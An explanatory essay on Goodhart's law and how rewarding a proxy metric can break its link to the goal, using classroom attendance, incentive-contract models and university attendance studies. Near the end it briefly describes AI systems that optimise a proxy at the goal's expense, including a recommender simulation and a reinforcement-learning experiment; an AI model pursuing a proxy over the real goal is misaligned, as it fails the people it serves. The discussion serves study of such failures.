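# When a rewarded metric does not cause the goal: how incentives break the link between a proxy and an outcome

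## Why a metric can predict a goal without producing it

Schools, hospitals, governments and firms often want an outcome that they cannot easily measure, so they commonly count something that goes along with it and reward the count. The outcome is the goal, and the counted quantity is the metric, or proxy. People usually choose a metric because the goal has tended to be high where the metric was high. That link can be good enough to predict the goal and still be a poor guide to what happens once people have a reason to push the metric up. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary targets that statistical regularities tend to collapse under that kind of pressure, and the problem is now called Goodhart's law.

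Students who come to class tend to get better grades, so a teacher might give marks for attendance in the hope that students will learn more. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, accepts that the marks may raise attendance. But if the students who would otherwise have stayed away sleep through the class or disturb the others, possibly nobody gains. He discusses this case under "causal forethought", one of five things he asks designers of metrics to think about. His general claim is that when a metric's relationship to the goal is unclear or non-causal, rewarding the metric can create incentives that "make the relationship between the metric and the goal disappear". The word "can" allows for rewards that work, and "unclear" covers metrics that help to cause the goal in a way nobody has worked out. Attendance is probably one of these, since a student who stays at home cannot learn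 from the lecture.

The claim is about the link between the metric and the goal, which can change separately from the goal itself. Suppose marks for attendance bring every student to every class. Attendance is now the same for everyone and predicts nothing, even if they all learned somewhat more than before. Or suppose each student comes to exactly three more classes and sleeps through them. The keenest students still have the best attendance and grades, so the link looks as strong as before, but nobody has learned anything extra. A teacher therefore can't find out whether the marks did any good by checking only whether attendance still predicts grades.

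In Manheim's other classroom example, the teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students then ask questions to raise their count, including questions that use up lesson time and get in the way of learning. This reward damages the goal, whereas sleeping through class leaves it unchanged.

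### How a link comes about

A metric and a goal can go together for several reasons, and the effect of a reward depends on the reason.

Rewarding a metric is simplest when the metric causes the goal. Vaccinations predict low rates of measles because they prevent measles, so a health service that pays clinics for each child vaccinated should get less of the disease, provided the clinics give the doses they record.

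A metric often predicts a goal because the goal causes the metric. A thermometer reads high because the room is warm. Someone rewarded for high readings can heat the room or hold a match under the bulb, and the match is easier. Manheim's 2016 essay *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* gives a similar example from a university statistics course. Good grades in the first course predict good grades in the next, largely because they reflect material the student has learned and will need again. If the department marks the first course more generously, the students feel better but start the second course knowing no more than they would have otherwise.

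Two things can also be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. For example, students at the front of a lecture hall may do better than those at the back because motivated students choose front seats and also work harder. In an earlier preprint of *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers a teacher who grades by seat position. He says that anyone who thinks through the causes will see that moving students around the room has minimal effect. Once sitting at the front earns marks, students will sit there for the marks, and seat position will no longer indicate motivation.

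In other cases, the metric leads to the goal only through an intermediate step. Attendance, for example, produces learning if the student listens. Before the reward, most students who attended came to listen, so attendance and attention usually went together. The reward depends only on attendance, but it may still increase learning if some of the students it draws in end up listening. How many do depends on the students and the lectures.

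A metric can correlate with an intermediate step, and that step with the goal, without the metric correlating with the goal. Manheim notes that tall people are better at basketball, and so are well-coordinated people, but very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones. (He calls this a failure of commutativity, but he is describing a failure of transitivity.)

Past records of a metric and a goal often fit more than one causal explanation. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Engineers may contribute more because they are already skilled, or they may become skilled by contributing. The company's records would show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases, but applicants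 who contribute more in response to the screening become better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

### Choosing cases and changing them

A metric can help predict a goal even if it doesn't cause it. Suppose a tutor needs ten students for an advanced seminar and picks those with the best attendance last year, without announcing the criterion in advance. She will probably get a good group. She hasn't changed anyone's attendance, so the students she picks still have whatever linked attendance to performance, whether that was motivation, attention or what they learned in the lectures. This is selection, which uses the metric to choose among existing cases. Intervention changes the metric's value, and the goal changes only if the intervention acts on something that affects it.

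*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the same distinction with two decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Kleinberg and colleagues thought economists undervalued prediction, and they argued that an important class of policy decisions resembles the umbrella decision. Rewarding a metric is more like paying for the rain dance. Even if the metric predicts the goal as well as clouds predict rain, the reward helps only if what people do to raise the metric also advances the goal.

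In practice, selection seldom leaves behaviour unchanged for long. Once students learn that attendance decides who gets into the seminar, they have a reason to attend, and the next year's selection is based on changed behaviour. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, describes a working paper that starts from the same idea, that introducing a predictive system into decisions about people is a change of policy, which an institution should evaluate against the decisions it would have made without the system.

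Computer scientists study such responses in strategic classification, which concerns automated decisions about people who adjust to the decision rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), an overview of the area, explains that some adjustments are real improvements, although early work treated them all as cheating. For example, a student who studies harder to pass an admissions threshold also becomes a better candidate. The overview separates causal features, which change a person's real outcome when the person changes them, from proxy features, which do not. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) adds that causal features can also help the predictor. If people are willing to adapt enough, those near the threshold move clear of it by changing something real, which leaves fewer doubtful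 cases. Under some conditions, people also end up better off than they would with an institution that ignored their responses.

### Finding out what a reward does

Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that make people improve is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which, because anyone with a general method for designing such rules could use it to work out the causes. Intuition is a weak substitute for knowing the causes. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, even though it sounds like it would.

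The clearest way to measure the effect of a reward is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides which students or schools receive it. With enough students or schools, the two groups start out alike on average, in motivation and everything else. If they later differ on the goal by more than chance can explain, the reward must have caused the difference.

When nobody can run an experiment, a rule with a cut-off can sometimes be used instead. If a college makes classes compulsory for students with an average below 60, students at 59 and 61 differ very little except in whether the rule applies to them, so a jump in later results at 60 is an estimate of the rule's effect. Statisticians call this design a regression discontinuity. The estimate applies to students near the cut-off, who may not resemble the rest.

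Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely results spread around their average. This makes studies with different tests roughly comparable. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

The effect of raising attendance also depends on how it is raised. A better timetable may bring in students who wanted to come but could not, while marks for attendance may bring in students who would rather be elsewhere. An experiment that randomises the timetable is therefore weak evidence about the effect of giving marks for attendance.

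### The Manheim and Garrabrant types

The failures so far have all been causal, but the link between a proxy and a goal can break in other ways. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) build on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant to distinguish four types of Goodhart effect. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

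The regressional type can occur without anyone changing their behaviour. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest metric values tend to have large positive errors as well as high goal values, so their goal values are on average lower than their metric values. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest people in the world are unlikely to include the best players. Any inexact metric has this fault, though selecting on it is normally still useful.

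In the extremal type, selection reaches values of the metric where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, so the relation between measured wind speed and damage changes where the damage is greatest. Sometimes the relation itself changes at the extremes. In other cases, the designer had only a simplified version of it that was accurate enough over the ordinary range.

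According to results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, reported in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of strict selection on a metric depends greatly on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are compared with very large values of the goal. As that tail grows heavier, stricter selection first becomes useless and then harmful, with the expected value of the goal falling as the threshold rises. The tutor with her ten seminar places is far from that point, but selection is not always safe just because it doesn't change the cases it selects from.

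Causal Goodhart begins with intervention. The person in charge, whom Manheim and Garrabrant call the regulator, acts on the system, and the action changes the relation between metric and goal. It comes in three forms:

- In a shared cause intervention, the regulator acts on a common cause of the two. A teacher whose students take two correlated tests might train general test-taking skill. That removes one of the reasons why the same students did well on both, so the correlation between the tests is likely to fall, although the outcome need not be worse than before.
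- In an intermediary intervention, the regulator acts on a step that lies between the goal and the metric. Aspirin works like this on a patient with an infection, bringing the temperature down while the infection carries on.
- In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric directly and touches nothing else, as when a teacher alters the grades.

The adversarial type involves other people with their own purposes. In one branch, people exploit a metric that they know the regulator will use. Another branch covers incentives. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the Cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In a normal Cobra effect, the regulator offers a reward, and the agent acts on a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked.

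Giving marks for attendance fits two of these types. The teacher doesn't change attendance herself but offers a reward that students respond to, which makes it a Cobra effect and so, in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, adversarial. It is also metric manipulation, because the students raise the metric without changing their motivation or attention. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this overlap. They describe their basic Cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart, and they say the case of the teacher who alters grades would be a different one if she were an agent and not the regulator. Attendance does not belong under intermediary intervention, even though attention is an intermediate step, because the chain in their diagram runs from the goal to the metric. The classroom chain runs the other way, and the step that fails comes after attendance.

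"Adversarial" is also a harsh word for a tired student. It is enough that students value marks and can earn them just by attending; they need not be working against the teacher or even thinking about her goals.

### Validity and the direction of the arrow

Manheim writes that a metric without a causal relation to the goal is invalid as well as risky, because "validity requires a causal relationship". He cites *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), an article on psychological testing, to support this claim.

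According to the article, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A few sentences later, when Manheim turns to incentives, he warns against metrics "that do not cause the eventual goal". This requires causation in the opposite direction, from the measurement to the attribute, so the first condition does not support the second.

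By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, an exam is a valid measure of knowledge if differences in knowledge produce the differences in scores. But raising a score with a red pen doesn't teach anyone anything, as Manheim argues in his essay on measurement. The number of vaccine doses given is not a valid measure of how little measles there is, because the absence of measles doesn't cause the doses, yet paying for doses is a sensible way to reduce measles. So validity in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good incentive. Other theorists of testing, who judge validity partly by how people use a score, would have suited Manheim's purpose better, because on their view rewarding the score would need its own justification.

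His practical advice survives, but it needs a different justification, which Miller and colleagues supply. They define improvement as the average change in the goal when people respond to a rule, and they count a rule that produces no such gain as an incentive to game the metric. They construct a case in which the metric has no influence on the goal. A cause X raises the goal Y, and Y raises the metric Z. The rule rewards only Z. People can raise Z directly, work on X, or do both, and each choice has a cost. If doing both has a lower cost than raising Z alone, people work on X as well, and the goal rises. The gain equals −C₁₂, where C₁₂ is a term in the cost function that is negative if each kind of effort lowers the cost of the other and positive if it raises it. If C₁₂ is zero, everyone games the metric and the goal does not change.

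A good incentive also requires that the easiest way to raise the metric raises the goal too. An exam with secret questions and honest marking comes close to meeting this condition, because most students have no easier way to get a high score than learning the material. If the questions leak the day before, knowledge still makes some difference to the scores, but learning the material is no longer the easiest way to raise them. The easiest way to raise attendance is to sit in the room, so rewarding it is worthwhile only if enough of the people sitting there start to listen.

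## The mechanism in numbers

Suppose that sitting in class does nothing for a student's chance of passing. Attendance can still predict who passes. In a hypothetical class of 100 students, 60 are motivated. They all attend, and 80% of them pass because they also work at home. The other 40 stay away, and 40% of them pass. The teacher sees 48 passes among 60 attenders and 16 among 40 absentees, a gap of 40 percentage points in the pass rate.

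She then offers a reward for attendance, but the reward doesn't count towards passing. Now 90% of each group comes to class, and the rest are away for reasons unrelated to how hard they work.

| | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated students in class | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Unmotivated students in class | 0 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Attendance | 60% | 90% |
| Pass rate of attenders | 80% | 64% |
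| Pass rate of absentees | 40% | 64% |
| Pass rate of the whole class | 64% | 64% |

Six in ten attenders are now motivated, the same share as among absentees. Attendance therefore no longer indicates motivation, and the gap in pass rates falls to zero, although nobody's chance of passing has changed. A teacher who thought attendance caused the original 40-point gap would have expected 30 more attenders to bring 12 more passes, raising the overall pass rate to 76%.

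The gap disappears completely only because the reward leaves both groups with the same attendance rate. If all 60 motivated students kept coming and 30 of the others joined them, attendance would again be 90%, but 67% of attenders would pass against 40% of absentees. A gap of 27 points would remain even though the reward had not improved anyone's chance of passing. If the classes did help the newcomers, raising their chance of passing from 40% to 50%, the gap would be 30 points, which the teacher could hardly tell from 27. The overall pass rate is a better guide, at 64% if the classes don't help and 67% if they do. But chance alone typically moves the number of passes in a class like this by four or five, so she would need results from many classes to be sure.

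### The same story in two equations

Real students are not simply motivated or unmotivated, and a linear model allows for degrees:

attendance = motivation + noise + response to the reward

grade = b × attendance + motivation + other noise

The number b is the effect on grades of raising attendance by one unit. In this example, b is zero, and motivation and the two noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Before the reward, attendance and grades each have a variance of 2. Motivation contributes 1 to each, so their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5.

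Now suppose that students respond to the reward by very different amounts, which are unrelated to motivation and have a variance of 8. The variance of attendance rises to 10, while the shared part is still 1, so the correlation falls to 1/√(10 × 2), or about 0.22. Average attendance may have risen a great deal, but average grades have not changed.

If everyone responds equally, as when each student slept through three extra classes, the correlation stays at exactly 0.5 and grades still don't move.

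Neither an intact correlation nor a weaker one shows whether the reward worked. With b at 0.1, the same varied responses to the reward cut the correlation from about 0.57 to 0.42, even though each extra unit of attendance adds 0.1 to a student's grade. With b at 0.5, the correlation rises from about 0.76 to 0.81, because the reward has created large differences in attendance and those differences now have a larger effect on grades.

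The slope of the line through the data is the average difference in grades between students whose attendance differs by one unit. It equals b + 1/(2 + v), where v is the variance of the responses. Before the reward, the slope is b + 0.5, which overstates the effect of attendance by half a grade point. With v at 8, it is b + 0.1. The more the reward varies attendance for reasons unrelated to motivation, the closer the slope comes to b, much as in a randomised experiment. So the reward can make attendance a worse predictor of grades and also make the new data a better guide to the effect of attendance.

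This depends on students' responses being unrelated to their motivation, which is doubtful in a real class. Motivated students already attend, so they can't increase their attendance much. In the class of 100, the increase came entirely from the unmotivated students. If the least motivated students respond so strongly that they attend more than the others, attendance and grades become negatively correlated, and attendance looks harmful even when it has no effect on grades.

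### How a reward does damage

When b is zero, the reward itself does no harm beyond its cost. It does harm when students give up something better to earn it. Suppose an extra hour in class adds 0.2 grade points but displaces half an hour of self-study, which adds 0.6 points an hour. The student gains 0.2 points and loses 0.3, for a net loss of 0.1. Attendance does produce learning here, and a study that held self-study constant would correctly find a positive effect. The reward still lowers grades because students cut back on self-study to attend.

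The break-even point is 20 minutes of lost study time. A student who would have spent the hour in bed loses no study time and gains the full 0.2 points, so the same reward can help some students and harm others.

Economists model this as a problem of dividing effort among several tasks. The standard theory of pay had focused on how it rewards productive work and determines who bears the risk of bad luck, but struggled to explain why so many employment contracts fix a wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, added that pay also directs a worker's attention among duties. If the employer can measure only some duties, rewarding those draws effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage may be better even when the available measure is accurate. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves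 out, such as encouraging curiosity.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how the American retailer Sears paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992 as California officials prepared to close the shops. By contrast, when a firm that installs car windscreens switched from salaries to payment per windscreen, output rose, partly because employees worked harder and partly because of the kind of worker the new pay attracted and kept. Gibbons regards the windscreen firm as an exception, since few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor.

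### Baker's angle

Over a decade, the economist George Baker studied how strong a reward should be when the metric captures only part of the goal. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that rewarding something other than the real objective generally falls short of the best possible incentives, even for workers who don't mind risk. The two-task version below follows Gibbons, with some changes of notation.

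A teacher puts effort a₁ into material that will be on the test and a₂ into material that will not. Each unit of a₁ adds f₁ to the metric and g₁ to the goal, and each unit of a₂ adds f₂ to the metric and g₂ to the goal. The weights on the two tasks are therefore f = (f₁, f₂) in the metric and g = (g₁, g₂) in the goal. Her disutility from effort is (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each further unit of effort on a task is harder than the last. The school pays her a salary plus s for each unit of the metric.

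She adds effort to each task until the burden of another unit equals the reward for it, which gives a₁ = s × f₁ and a₂ = s × f₂. The strength of the reward, s, determines how hard she works, but the metric alone determines how she divides her effort between the tasks, so changing s cannot correct a bad division.

The surplus is the value of the goal minus the cost of the effort. Her pay drops out, because it only moves money from the school to her. Write g·f for g₁f₁ + g₂f₂, and f·f and g·g in the same way. The surplus is then

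s(g·f) − s²(f·f)/2

and it is largest when s = (g·f)/(f·f). At that strength it equals (g·f)²/(2 f·f). If the school could reward the goal itself, she would choose a₁ = g₁ and a₂ = g₂, and the surplus would be (g·g)/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the attainable surplus that the metric can deliver:

(g·f)² / [(f·f)(g·g)]

This is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g. The school can get everything if the two vectors point the same way and nothing if they are at a right angle, in which case the best reward is zero.

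For example, suppose the metric counts only the tested material, so that f = (1, 0), and the untested material matters somewhat more to the goal, with g = (0.6, 0.8). The best incentive strength is 0.6. At that strength, the teacher puts 0.6 units of effort into the tested material and none into the rest. The goal rises by 0.36 and the effort costs 0.18, which leaves a surplus of 0.18. That is 36% of the 0.5 surplus that a perfect metric would produce.

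A school that set the strength at 1, because it counted each test point as a full point toward the goal, would get a surplus of only 0.1. At 1.2, twice the best strength, the surplus is zero. The goal keeps rising with the reward, but above 0.6 the burden of the extra effort exceeds the value of the gain.

Improving the metric raises the share far more than fine-tuning s does. If the school added even a crude measure of the untested work and gave the two equal weight, f would be (1, 1) and the share would rise from 36% to 98%, although the weights still wouldn't match the goal's. The metric's scale makes no difference. If the test had ten times as many points, the best reward per point would be a tenth as large and the share would still be 36%.

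*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes metrics by two properties, distortion and risk. The angle measures distortion. Risk matters because test scores also depend on luck, and a teacher who dislikes uncertain pay must be paid more to accept it. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) gives the best strength with risk included as (g·f)/(f·f + rσ²), where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the luck in the metric. If rσ² is 1 in the example, the best strength falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

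The simple model leaves out displacement. Gibbons points out that its cost function excludes cases where tasks compete for the worker's attention, which may be important. Adding a term k × a₁ × a₂ to the cost includes them. Suppose the teacher would do some untested work anyway, out of interest. Each extra unit of effort on tested material then displaces k units of untested work, and the goal changes by 0.6 − 0.8k. If k is above 0.75, any reward for the test score lowers the goal. The student who gave up half an hour of self-study for each class hour had a k of 0.5, which was enough to do harm because the class was worth so much less than the study.

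A narrow metric can also work if the teacher cares about the untested work. Without displacement, a teacher who would put 0.8 units into untested material for its own sake, and who is paid 0.6 per unit of the test score, divides her effort exactly as the school wants. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau (2026) derives a related result, that firms do best to hire managers whose preferences lean towards what is hard to measure, and can then strongly reward what is easier to measure. This could explain why companies committed to environmental and social aims often link little of a chief executive's pay to those aims but appoint people who care about them.

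### Why old data don't reveal the angle

The angle depends on how another unit of effort changes the metric and the goal. The correlation between their observed levels also depends on everything else that affects them, so a school can't find the angle just by checking how closely test scores have followed real learning in the past. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the confusion between the two.

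In Gibbons's example, a firm's accounting earnings and share price both rise and fall with the business cycle, and may be highly correlated for that reason alone. A manager rewarded for earnings still has a reason to neglect long-term investments, which affect the share price but not this year's earnings.

The same can happen in schools, where family background has the role that motivation has in the attendance equations. Suppose all teachers work equally hard, and family background accounts for nine tenths of the variance in both test scores and learning. The correlation between scores and learning is then 0.9, whatever f and g are. Paying for scores would still be useless if the two vectors were at right angles. Conversely, if f and g point the same way but luck accounts for most of the variance in both measurements, scores and learning may be almost uncorrelated in the old data, yet a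 reward would work perfectly for teachers who don't mind the risk.

A small trial of the reward does better. If the school raises s by 0.1 in the example, the metric rises by 0.1 and the goal by 0.06. The ratio of the second gain to the first, 0.6, is the best strength, because each unit of s adds f·f to the metric and g·f to the goal, and the best strength is g·f divided by f·f. So the school could learn how hard to push the test score without knowing either vector, provided it can measure the goal during the trial. It would not learn the angle, which also depends on the value of the untested work that the trial did not change, so it would still not know how much it could gain from a better metric.

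Some institutions collect a good measure but deliberately don't base pay on it. Kaarbøe and Olsen recount Baker's example of a school system that tests its pupils but doesn't use the scores to motivate teachers, because teachers would then teach to the test. They add that leaving scores out of pay may not prevent this. If good results make a teacher look talented, they can lead to a later pay rise or a choice of classes, which gives her a reason to teach to the test anyway. Data collected before an official reward is introduced may therefore already reflect some of the behaviour the reward would encourage.

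### Pushing harder

In Baker's model, too strong a reward wastes effort, but a given metric doesn't get worse as people try harder to raise it. In practice it may, because people look for new ways to do so. A student who wants a good attendance record can come and listen, come and sleep, or ask a friend to sign the register. She is also selecting among courses of action, and the harder she searches, the more likely she is to find one that raises the metric without advancing the goal.

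El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved several of the results on strict selection mentioned earlier. They write the metric as the goal plus an error and look at the options that score above a rising cut-off. In most of their results, the error is independent of the goal.

The tail of the error matters a great deal. If a good option is worth 1 and a worthless one is worth 0, the good option needs an error of 10 to reach a cut-off of 11, while the worthless one needs an error of 11. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of 11 is far rarer than one of 10, and the good option's advantage grows as the cut-off rises. Stricter selection therefore keeps improving the goal, although the metric slowly becomes less useful for distinguishing good options from bad within the selected group.

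Now suppose that each further unit of error is half as common as the last. The good option is then twice as likely as the worthless one to clear the cut-off, however high it is. If no option can be worth more than 1, raising the cut-off further neither helps nor hurts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.

Errors can also have a heavier tail, where an error twice as large is only eight times rarer. The good option is then eight times as likely as the worthless one to pass a cut-off of 2, but only about 1.3 times as likely to pass a cut-off of 11. The average value of the options that pass therefore falls as the cut-off rises, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart. In this example, the average falls only towards that of options picked at random, so a very high cut-off loses what a moderate one had gained.

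A metric can also become more reliable at its highest scores. This happens when extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors, because the highest scores then come mainly from such options. Knowing only that a metric has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

For errors with heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.9, taking less than about the top half is risky. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit can be too strict. In another of their examples, where the goal also has a heavy tail, the rough limit would have been the top one in 256, but harm began only at about the top one in four million. *Take Goodhart Seriously*, which applies their distinction to AI systems, argues that nobody can locate the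 breaking point in advance.

The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is hard to defend when people are rewarded for the metric. A student whose friend signs in for them gets full attendance but learns nothing, so the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest, searching harder for a high metric score can make the expected goal fall without limit, even if the errors average zero at every value of the goal.

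El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has already seen. The metric was an estimate of his satisfaction that understated this drift. Across the candidate systems, it had a correlation of 0.8 with his true satisfaction. But out of 100,000 candidates, the one with the highest metric scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best scored 56,539. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show how selecting a system can become an intervention on the user. The candidates change his tastes in different ways, and the metric fails because it underestimates that effect.

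A "goal plus error" formula doesn't specify the source of the error. In their 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi therefore studied models that learn without accounting for causes, and concluded that such models will end up optimizing for something other than the true goal. Their analysis covers the familiar common cause, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

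An earlier experiment suggests that how a system learns also matters. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton gave standard learning programs a simple task containing a variable that was correlated with the goal but did not reliably cause it. The correlation misled an off-policy program, which can learn from behaviour other than its own current behaviour, but not an on-policy program, which learns from the results of what it is currently doing. The off-policy program is like a teacher who relies on last year's attendance records, while the on-policy program is like one who tries the reward and then looks at the grades.

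## Compulsory attendance at university

Class attendance predicts college grades better than any other known measure, including school grades, study habits and scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. *Class Attendance in College* (Credé, Roch and Kieszczynka, 2010) combined 69 samples totalling 21,195 students and found a correlation of .44 between attendance in a class and the grade in that class. The researchers left out courses where attendance counted towards the grade, because attendance would have been correlated partly with itself.

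They also looked for studies comparing grades with and without compulsory attendance, and found only three usable ones, with 1,421 students in total. Average grades were 0.21 standard deviations higher where attendance was compulsory (d = .21).

The .44 and .21 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. A correlation of .44 means that students whose attendance is one standard deviation above average tend to have grades 0.44 standard deviations above average. The .21 is the gap between the averages of two groups, which is equivalent to a correlation of only about .10.

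The .44 is for attendance and the .10 is for a rule, so comparing them would still be a mistake. A rule's effect on grades depends on how much it changes attendance. If the whole link between attendance and grades were causal, a rule that raised attendance by half a standard deviation would raise grades by 0.22 standard deviations, almost exactly what the three studies found. If the rule raised attendance by a full standard deviation, the same result would mean that only about half the link was causal. We can't work out how much of the link is causal from these two numbers without knowing how much attendance rose.

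Credé and colleagues also looked for a common cause of attendance and grades. If motivation explained the link, it should correlate strongly with attendance, but the correlation was only .11. It was .24 for conscientiousness and about zero for SAT scores. To produce a correlation of .44 between attendance and grades by itself, a trait would need to correlate with both at, for example, .66, and no trait they examined came close. But a questionnaire is a rough measure of motivation, and it may miss a student's motivation to attend a particular course. The researchers were hesitant to infer causes from correlations. They pointed out that lecturers may hint in class at what will be on the exam, in which case attendance would raise grades without improving learning as much. Poor marks may also discourage students from attending, so that the goal affects the metric.

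One of the three studies suggests that compulsory attendance mainly helps students who would otherwise get low grades. Credé and colleagues reanalysed its data on 835 psychology students and found that 12.6% got a D or an F when attendance was voluntary, compared with 3.9% when it was compulsory. The share of A grades hardly differed.

### A Dutch rule with a cut-off

*The price of forced attendance* (Kapoor, Oosterveen and Webbink, 2020) studies a much stricter rule in the economics programme of a large public university in the Netherlands, where grades run from 1 to 10. Students with a first-year average below 7 had to attend 70% of the tutorials in each of their second-year courses. Anyone who fell short could not sit the final exam and had to wait a full year to take the course again. Like a reward for high attendance, this penalty for low attendance gives students a reason to raise the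 metric.

Students missed the attendance target in fewer than one in 200 of their courses. They typically attended about 90% of tutorials, perhaps to make sure they met the target. The rule could take up about 250 hours of a student's time each year in tutorials and travel.

The rule had a cut-off, so Kapoor and colleagues could use a regression discontinuity design, comparing 524 students whose averages were within 0.365 points of 7. Students had known about the rule since early in their first year and might have tried to finish just above 7, but the researchers found no unusual cluster of averages there.

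Across all eight courses with tutorials, the rule had no detectable effect on grades. The estimate was a loss of 0.04 standard deviations, and a gain of more than about 0.1 was unlikely. However, the courses differed in how they treated students above the cut-off, and so in how much the rule changed attendance:

| Students above 7 | Courses | Effect of the rule on attendance | Effect of the rule on grades (standard deviations) |
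|---|---|---|---|
| Free to stay away | 2 | +31 points | −0.18 |
| Strongly encouraged to attend | 3 | +13 points | +0.04 |
| Lost marks for absence | 3 | none | −0.03 |

In the last three courses, students on both sides of the cut-off had to attend, so those courses provide no evidence on the value of attendance. In the two courses where students above 7 could stay away, the rule raised attendance by more than half, and grades fell by 0.16 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the analysis. The estimate of 0.26 is significant at the usual 5% level, but the estimate of 0.18 is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance up to one time in ten if the rule had no effect.

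If the correlation of .44 between tutorial attendance and grades were entirely causal, 31 more points of attendance would raise grades by about 0.47 standard deviations, since attendance had a standard deviation of 29 points among students just above the cut-off. The fall in grades might be due to chance, but the data clearly rule out a gain of that size.

The rule also changed how attendance was related to grades. Students just below the cut-off attended 90% of tutorials and had an average grade of 6.33, while those just above it attended 77% and averaged 6.81. Between these groups, higher attendance now went with lower grades, mostly because the rule applied to the students who had done worse the year before. The linear model predicts this reversal when the weaker students respond most.

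The university abolished the rule in 2014, and the affected students learned of this only after their second year had begun. They had therefore had the same reason as earlier students to finish above 7, but those who fell short no longer had to attend. In the two voluntary courses, students with averages between 6.9 and 7 now received a mean grade of 6.75, compared with 6.40 for such students under the rule. The later mean is based on only 38 course grades, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the conclusion that the rule had lowered grades.

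### What the extra hours displaced

Kapoor and colleagues think grades fell because the rule stopped students from choosing their own mix of classes and private study. This happened to the student who gained 0.2 grade points from an hour in class but lost 0.3 from missed self-study. The researchers' evidence comes from course evaluations, which asked students about lectures and total study time.

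In the two voluntary courses, students under the rule were 25 percentage points more likely to report going to lectures, although lectures were optional for everyone. Once they had travelled to campus for a tutorial, going to a lecture took little extra effort. Their total study time, including classes, rose by about two hours a week per course, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. If total study time did stay the same, self-study must have fallen, because class time rose.

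That is doubtful, since only 20% of students filled in the evaluations. By a rough calculation from the timetable, the extra tutorials and lectures would have taken 1 to 2.5 hours a week in each course. The reported rise of two hours would cover most or all of that time, so self-study would have stayed about the same.

Another finding fits the explanation poorly. The rule raised attendance most among students who lived far away and those who had often skipped tutorials in their first year. If lost time were lowering grades, these students' grades should have suffered most, but they did no worse than the others. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that students with long journeys may have studied on the way.

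They have a better case against the other explanations. The tutorials in the two voluntary courses were probably not bad, since in the year after the abolition students rated the teaching assistants there at least as highly as those in other courses. It also seems unlikely that the lectures in the voluntary courses already taught everything the exam required. If they had, students under the rule should have benefited from going to more of them. Students also did not rate the lecturers any higher than in other courses.

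Kapoor and colleagues also set aside a third explanation, that weaker students held each other back. The rule did put these students in the same rooms more often, because they all attended more, but the first-year grades of a student's classmates made little difference to the student's own results. Something else about the courses could still be responsible, since there were only two in the group. Displaced study is the most plausible remaining explanation, though nobody observed it directly.

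### Where attendance raised exam scores

A similar rule had the opposite result in three large economics classes. Dobkin, Gil and Marion (2010), in *Skipping class in college and exam performance*, required students who scored below the median on the midterm to attend for the rest of the course. Among students near the median, the rule raised attendance after the midterm by 36 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a 10-point increase in attendance over the whole course raised the final exam score by 0.17 standard deviations. If the midterm came halfway through, the rule would have raised overall attendance by about 18 points and final exam scores by about 0.3 standard deviations.

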